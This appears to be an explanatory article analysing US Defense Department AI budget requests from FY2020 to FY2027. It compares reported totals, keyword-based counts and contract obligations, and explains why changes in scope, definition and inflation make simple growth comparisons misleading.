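| 2022 | $874 million | +3.9% | GAO | Same as FY2021 |
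| 2023 | $1.1 billion | +26% | Department of Defense | "Core AI" |
| 2024 | $1.8 billion | +64% | DefenseScoop | AI-enabled capabilities, possibly more |
| 2025 | $1.8 billion | None | DefenseScoop | AI-enabled capabilities, workforce, data management |
| 2026 | No comparable total has turned up | | | |
| 2027 | No single total; three items add up to $48.9 billion | Not comparable | Department of War | Mostly computing infrastructure |

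The FY2020 figure drew criticism for being too small. Susanna Blume, then director of the defense program at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, noted that $927 million was about 0.13 percent of a $718 billion request. She asked whether the United States would lead in AI or react to advances by China. The FY2022 share was slightly lower, at 0.12 percent. Blume used the department's own figure, which may have been incomplete, as the figures for the next two years were. But even triple that amount would have been less than half of 1 percent of the request, so her point doesn't depend on the exact figure.

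The JAIC probably didn't cause the fall in FY2021. The center's budget rose from $242.5 million in FY2020 to $278.2 million in FY2021, according to GAO, while the reported total fell by $86 million. If both totals included the center's whole budget, the rest of the total fell by 18 percent, from $684.5 million to $562.8 million. Either the department asked for less for its other AI work or it stopped counting some of it.

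### Why Bloomberg's count rose

Bloomberg Government's keyword count, which Stanford HAI published, rose from $8.68 billion in FY2020 to $9.26 billion in FY2021 and $10.0 billion in FY2022. It increased by 15 percent over two years in which the reported figure fell by 5.7 percent.

Both trends can be correct, because a keyword count adds up whole programs. Suppose a $100 million radar program adds $2 million of machine learning, and its budget description now mentions it. The keyword count rises by $100 million, while actual AI spending rises by $2 million. The reported figure may not change, since the department may not count AI inside radar programs.

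The Bloomberg series also mixes enacted and requested amounts. In its breakdown by organization, Stanford HAI labels the FY2020 and FY2021 amounts as enacted and the FY2022 amount as requested, while the department's own figures are all requests. This mix doesn't explain the rise and probably makes the last increase look too small, because Stanford HAI expected the $10.0 billion to grow once Congress had acted.

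A later count moved the opposite way. Deltek's *Examining AI-Related Programs in the FY 2025 Defense RDT&E and Procurement Budget* (2024), a market analysis, found $20.9 billion in AI-related programs in the FY2025 request. That was only $25 million more than in FY2024 and $2.4 billion less than the enacted amount for FY2023, although the reported figure had risen from $1.1 billion to $1.8 billion over those two years. Deltek found no drop in the number of AI-related programs. The total fell because one or two programs in each part of the department lost a lot of money, and many of them seemed to contain other technologies. (Deltek also counts procurement and uses its own keywords, so $10.0 billion and $20.9 billion don't show that AI spending doubled.)

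### Three versions of the FY2023 figure

The department gave no dollar figure for AI when it released the FY2023 request in March 2022, but the overview book that followed in April included "$1.1 billion for core AI". Defense One's *New Tech Budget Request is the Defense Department’s Largest Ever* named several AI programs at the time of the release but gave no total. Comptroller Mike McCord said the department was "still arm wrestling the database" for the exact amount, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon’s largest ever RDT&E budget request reflects AI prioritization* (2022). *Pentagon’s $1.8 billion AI request keeps US in ‘race to achieve superiority’* (Elkind, 2023) reported that the FY2023 request had no dollar figure for AI, which was true only until the overview book came out.

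A news report on the 433rd Airlift Wing's website about Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin's testimony gives a third figure, $2 billion for AI research. The $2 billion may have a wider scope, since "core AI" was also the name of just one of the three categories in the JAIC's inventory. The $1.1 billion is the one to cite because it comes from the budget document. The choice determines whether the $1.8 billion for FY2024 is a 64 percent increase over $1.1 billion or a 10 percent cut from $2 billion.

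AI did not stand out among the department's technology priorities that year. The reported request for AI grew by 26 percent, compared with 24 percent for hypersonic weapons and 43 percent for microelectronics. The request for 5G fell by 37 percent.

### Whether the scope changed by FY2024

DefenseScoop and Elkind both put the FY2024 figure at $1.8 billion, and Elkind places it in the research budget. According to a DefenseScoop report reposted by Beaufort County Now, the money was for delivering and adopting "AI/ML-enabled capabilities" (ML is machine learning) on secure platforms. The department described the FY2025 amount in nearly the same words and added workforce development and department-wide data management.

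That description is broader than "core AI" and resembles the job of the new Chief Digital and AI Office, which combined the JAIC with the chief data officer's staff and the Defense Digital Service. A senior official said in February 2022 that the office would have a $500 million budget, Breaking Defense reported, compared with $278.2 million for the JAIC in FY2021. If the department counted the new office's whole budget as AI, as it apparently had with the JAIC's, the merger alone would have raised the total.

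The $1.8 billion figure therefore very probably has a wider scope than the $874 million figure. The share of the $926 million increase that came from the wider scope is unknown. When DefenseScoop asked in March 2024 which programs made up the $1.8 billion, officials could not immediately list them.

Officials attributed the flat FY2025 request to the Fiscal Responsibility Act, a 2023 law that capped federal spending in exchange for suspending the debt limit. The request fell short of what Senator Mike Rounds, a leader of the Senate AI Caucus, had called for a year earlier, when he told Fox News that AI funding should grow faster than inflation.

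### The FY2027 request

In April 2026 the department requested $46.0 billion for "sovereign AI infrastructure", meaning government-owned computing centers and portable computing units for use in the field. It also requested $2.4 billion for classified work called "AI-enabled deterrence" and $500 million for projects in areas such as intelligence reporting and equipment maintenance. The three items total $48.9 billion, which is 56 times the FY2022 figure and 3.4 percent of the department's $1.45 trillion request.

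Nearly all the FY2027 money is for computing capacity, so the factor of 56 is not a growth rate. MeriTalk also describes the $46 billion as funding a multi-year effort, so that amount shouldn't be compared with a single year's figure. Defence Blog, a military news site, found that the procurement part of the program had received nothing in FY2025 or FY2026.

All three items are in the mandatory part of the request, which is separate from the annual appropriations acts. The administration wanted Congress to approve this part through reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass budget bills by a simple majority. Congress could therefore pass a normal defense appropriations act without providing any of the $48.9 billion. The figure can be quoted as spending only if a reconciliation law has provided the money.

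A better comparison combines AI with joint command and control, the effort to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the armed forces. In FY2024 the department requested $3.2 billion for the two, with $1.8 billion for AI and $1.4 billion for joint command and control. For FY2027, MeriTalk reports $58.5 billion. Without the $46 billion for infrastructure, that total is $12.5 billion, about four times the FY2024 request. The comparison is still rough because the FY2027 total includes the Maven Smart System, which may not have been part of the FY2024 amounts.

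### Autonomous systems

The department has published separate figures for autonomous systems, such as drones. It listed $1.7 billion for them in FY2021, alongside $841 million for AI, and reportedly asked for $13.4 billion in FY2026. The $13.4 billion is about fifteen times the $874 million request, but that ratio doesn't measure growth in AI spending because the larger figure is for autonomous systems.

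For FY2027 the Department of War's *Budget Overview* (2026) has $53.6 billion for "drone dominance" and $20.6 billion for other autonomous and remotely operated systems. At the budget briefing, acting comptroller Jay Hurst called it the country's largest investment ever in drone warfare and counter-drone technology, DefenseScoop (2026) reported. The $53.6 billion breaks down as follows:

- $16.9 billion to buy unmanned systems
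- $14.4 billion for defenses against other countries' drones and similar threats
- $13.5 billion for logistics
- $4.5 billion for "collaborative autonomy", the software and controls that let unmanned systems work together
- $4.3 billion for personnel, exercises and support

Only the $4.5 billion item is clearly close to AI.

The $20.6 billion for FY2027 is probably the better match for the $13.4 billion for FY2026, and it is 54 percent higher. Adding the $53.6 billion for drones brings the FY2027 total to $74.2 billion, or 5.5 times the FY2026 amount. But the drone money is for the Defense Autonomous Working Group, which had just $225.9 million in FY2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026), so nearly all of the $13.4 billion must have been for other systems. The $53.6 billion is also a multi-year amount, and it depends on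 reconciliation, as Defense Daily's *DoD Details Massive Drone, Industrial Base Investment In FY ‘27* (2026) reported for most of the planned drone spending.

### What contracts show

Contract records are a useful check because they don't depend on how the department adds up its budget. However, they measure obligations rather than requests. An obligation is a binding commitment to pay, which the government makes when it signs or extends a contract. Obligations can come a year or more after the request, since research money usually stays available for two years.

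Contract data from the years around FY2022 weakly support the dip in the reported figure. Stanford HAI found that federal spending on AI contracts fell 9 percent, from $1.97 billion in 2020 to $1.79 billion in 2021. The Defense Department accounted for almost two-thirds of the 2021 total, but its own spending may not have followed the same trend.

For later years, the Brookings Institution review *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) covers federal contracts with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their descriptions. The review's three periods differ in length, so the table adds a yearly average.

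| Period | Obligations | Average per year | Potential value |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 to January 2022 | $261 million | About $50 million | $355 million |
| January 2022 to September 2023 | $675 million | About $400 million | $4.6 billion |
| September 2023 to March 2026 | $7.2 billion | About $2.9 billion | $91.8 billion |

These amounts cover the whole government, but most of the money is for defense. Henshall reported in TIME that the department's obligations rose from $190 million in the first period to $557 million in the second. In the third period, the department accounted for 98.9 percent of the potential value, which is what the government would pay if it used every contract in full. Potential value is a poor measure of spending because most of it is in contracts under which the government prices and places each order separately. By March 2026, the government had committed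 only 8 percent of the $91.8 billion.

The review's narrow search also misses a lot of spending. It finds an average of $50 million a year for the entire government in the first period, while Bloomberg found $1.14 billion for the Defense Department in 2021 alone. Some of the growth may come from officials using the term "AI" more often in contract descriptions. The review also gives 657 defense contracts for the second period but only 489 contracts in total, so some of its numbers must be cumulative or wrong. Still, the sevenfold rise in yearly obligations between the last two periods is large enough to suggest that some of the increase from $874 million to $1.8 billion was real, even if the scope widened too.

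### How to compare two years

Four checks will catch most bad comparisons. The example here is FY2022 and FY2027.

1. Match the scope. The FY2022 figure included the JAIC's operating budget and missed some of the AI inside other programs. Nothing in the FY2027 request has the same boundaries. Removing the $46 billion for infrastructure leaves $2.9 billion, but that omits any AI money in the regular part of the request.
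2. Match request with request. Both figures pass this check, although part of the FY2027 money is for later years. To see how a mismatch misleads, take FY2024, when Senate appropriators proposed $281 million more for AI than the department had requested, according to Shephard Media's *US to increase funds for artificial intelligence capabilities in FY2024*. Comparing their total with the FY2025 request would show a $281 million cut, when the two requests were the same.
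3. Adjust for inflation. This matters most when the figures are close. US consumer prices rose about 8 percent in 2022, so the 3.9 percent increase for FY2022 was probably a cut in real terms. It matters much less for FY2027. If prices rose by 20 percent between the two years, the $874 million would be worth about $1.05 billion in FY2027 dollars, and the ratio would drop from 56 to 47.
4. Look for a change in definition. The department's label went from "AI" to "core AI" in FY2023 and then to AI-enabled capabilities, while the FY2027 items are mainly computing infrastructure. The definition of AI changed as well. The 2018 strategy called it an ability of machines, and the FY2023 overview book called it a "software engineering discipline".

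The comparison fails the first and last checks, so it doesn't give a valid growth rate. The department did request far more for AI in FY2027, mostly for computing capacity. FY2025 is a better basis for a percentage. That year's request was 106 percent above the FY2022 figure before inflation, but any use of that percentage should note that the scope probably widened.
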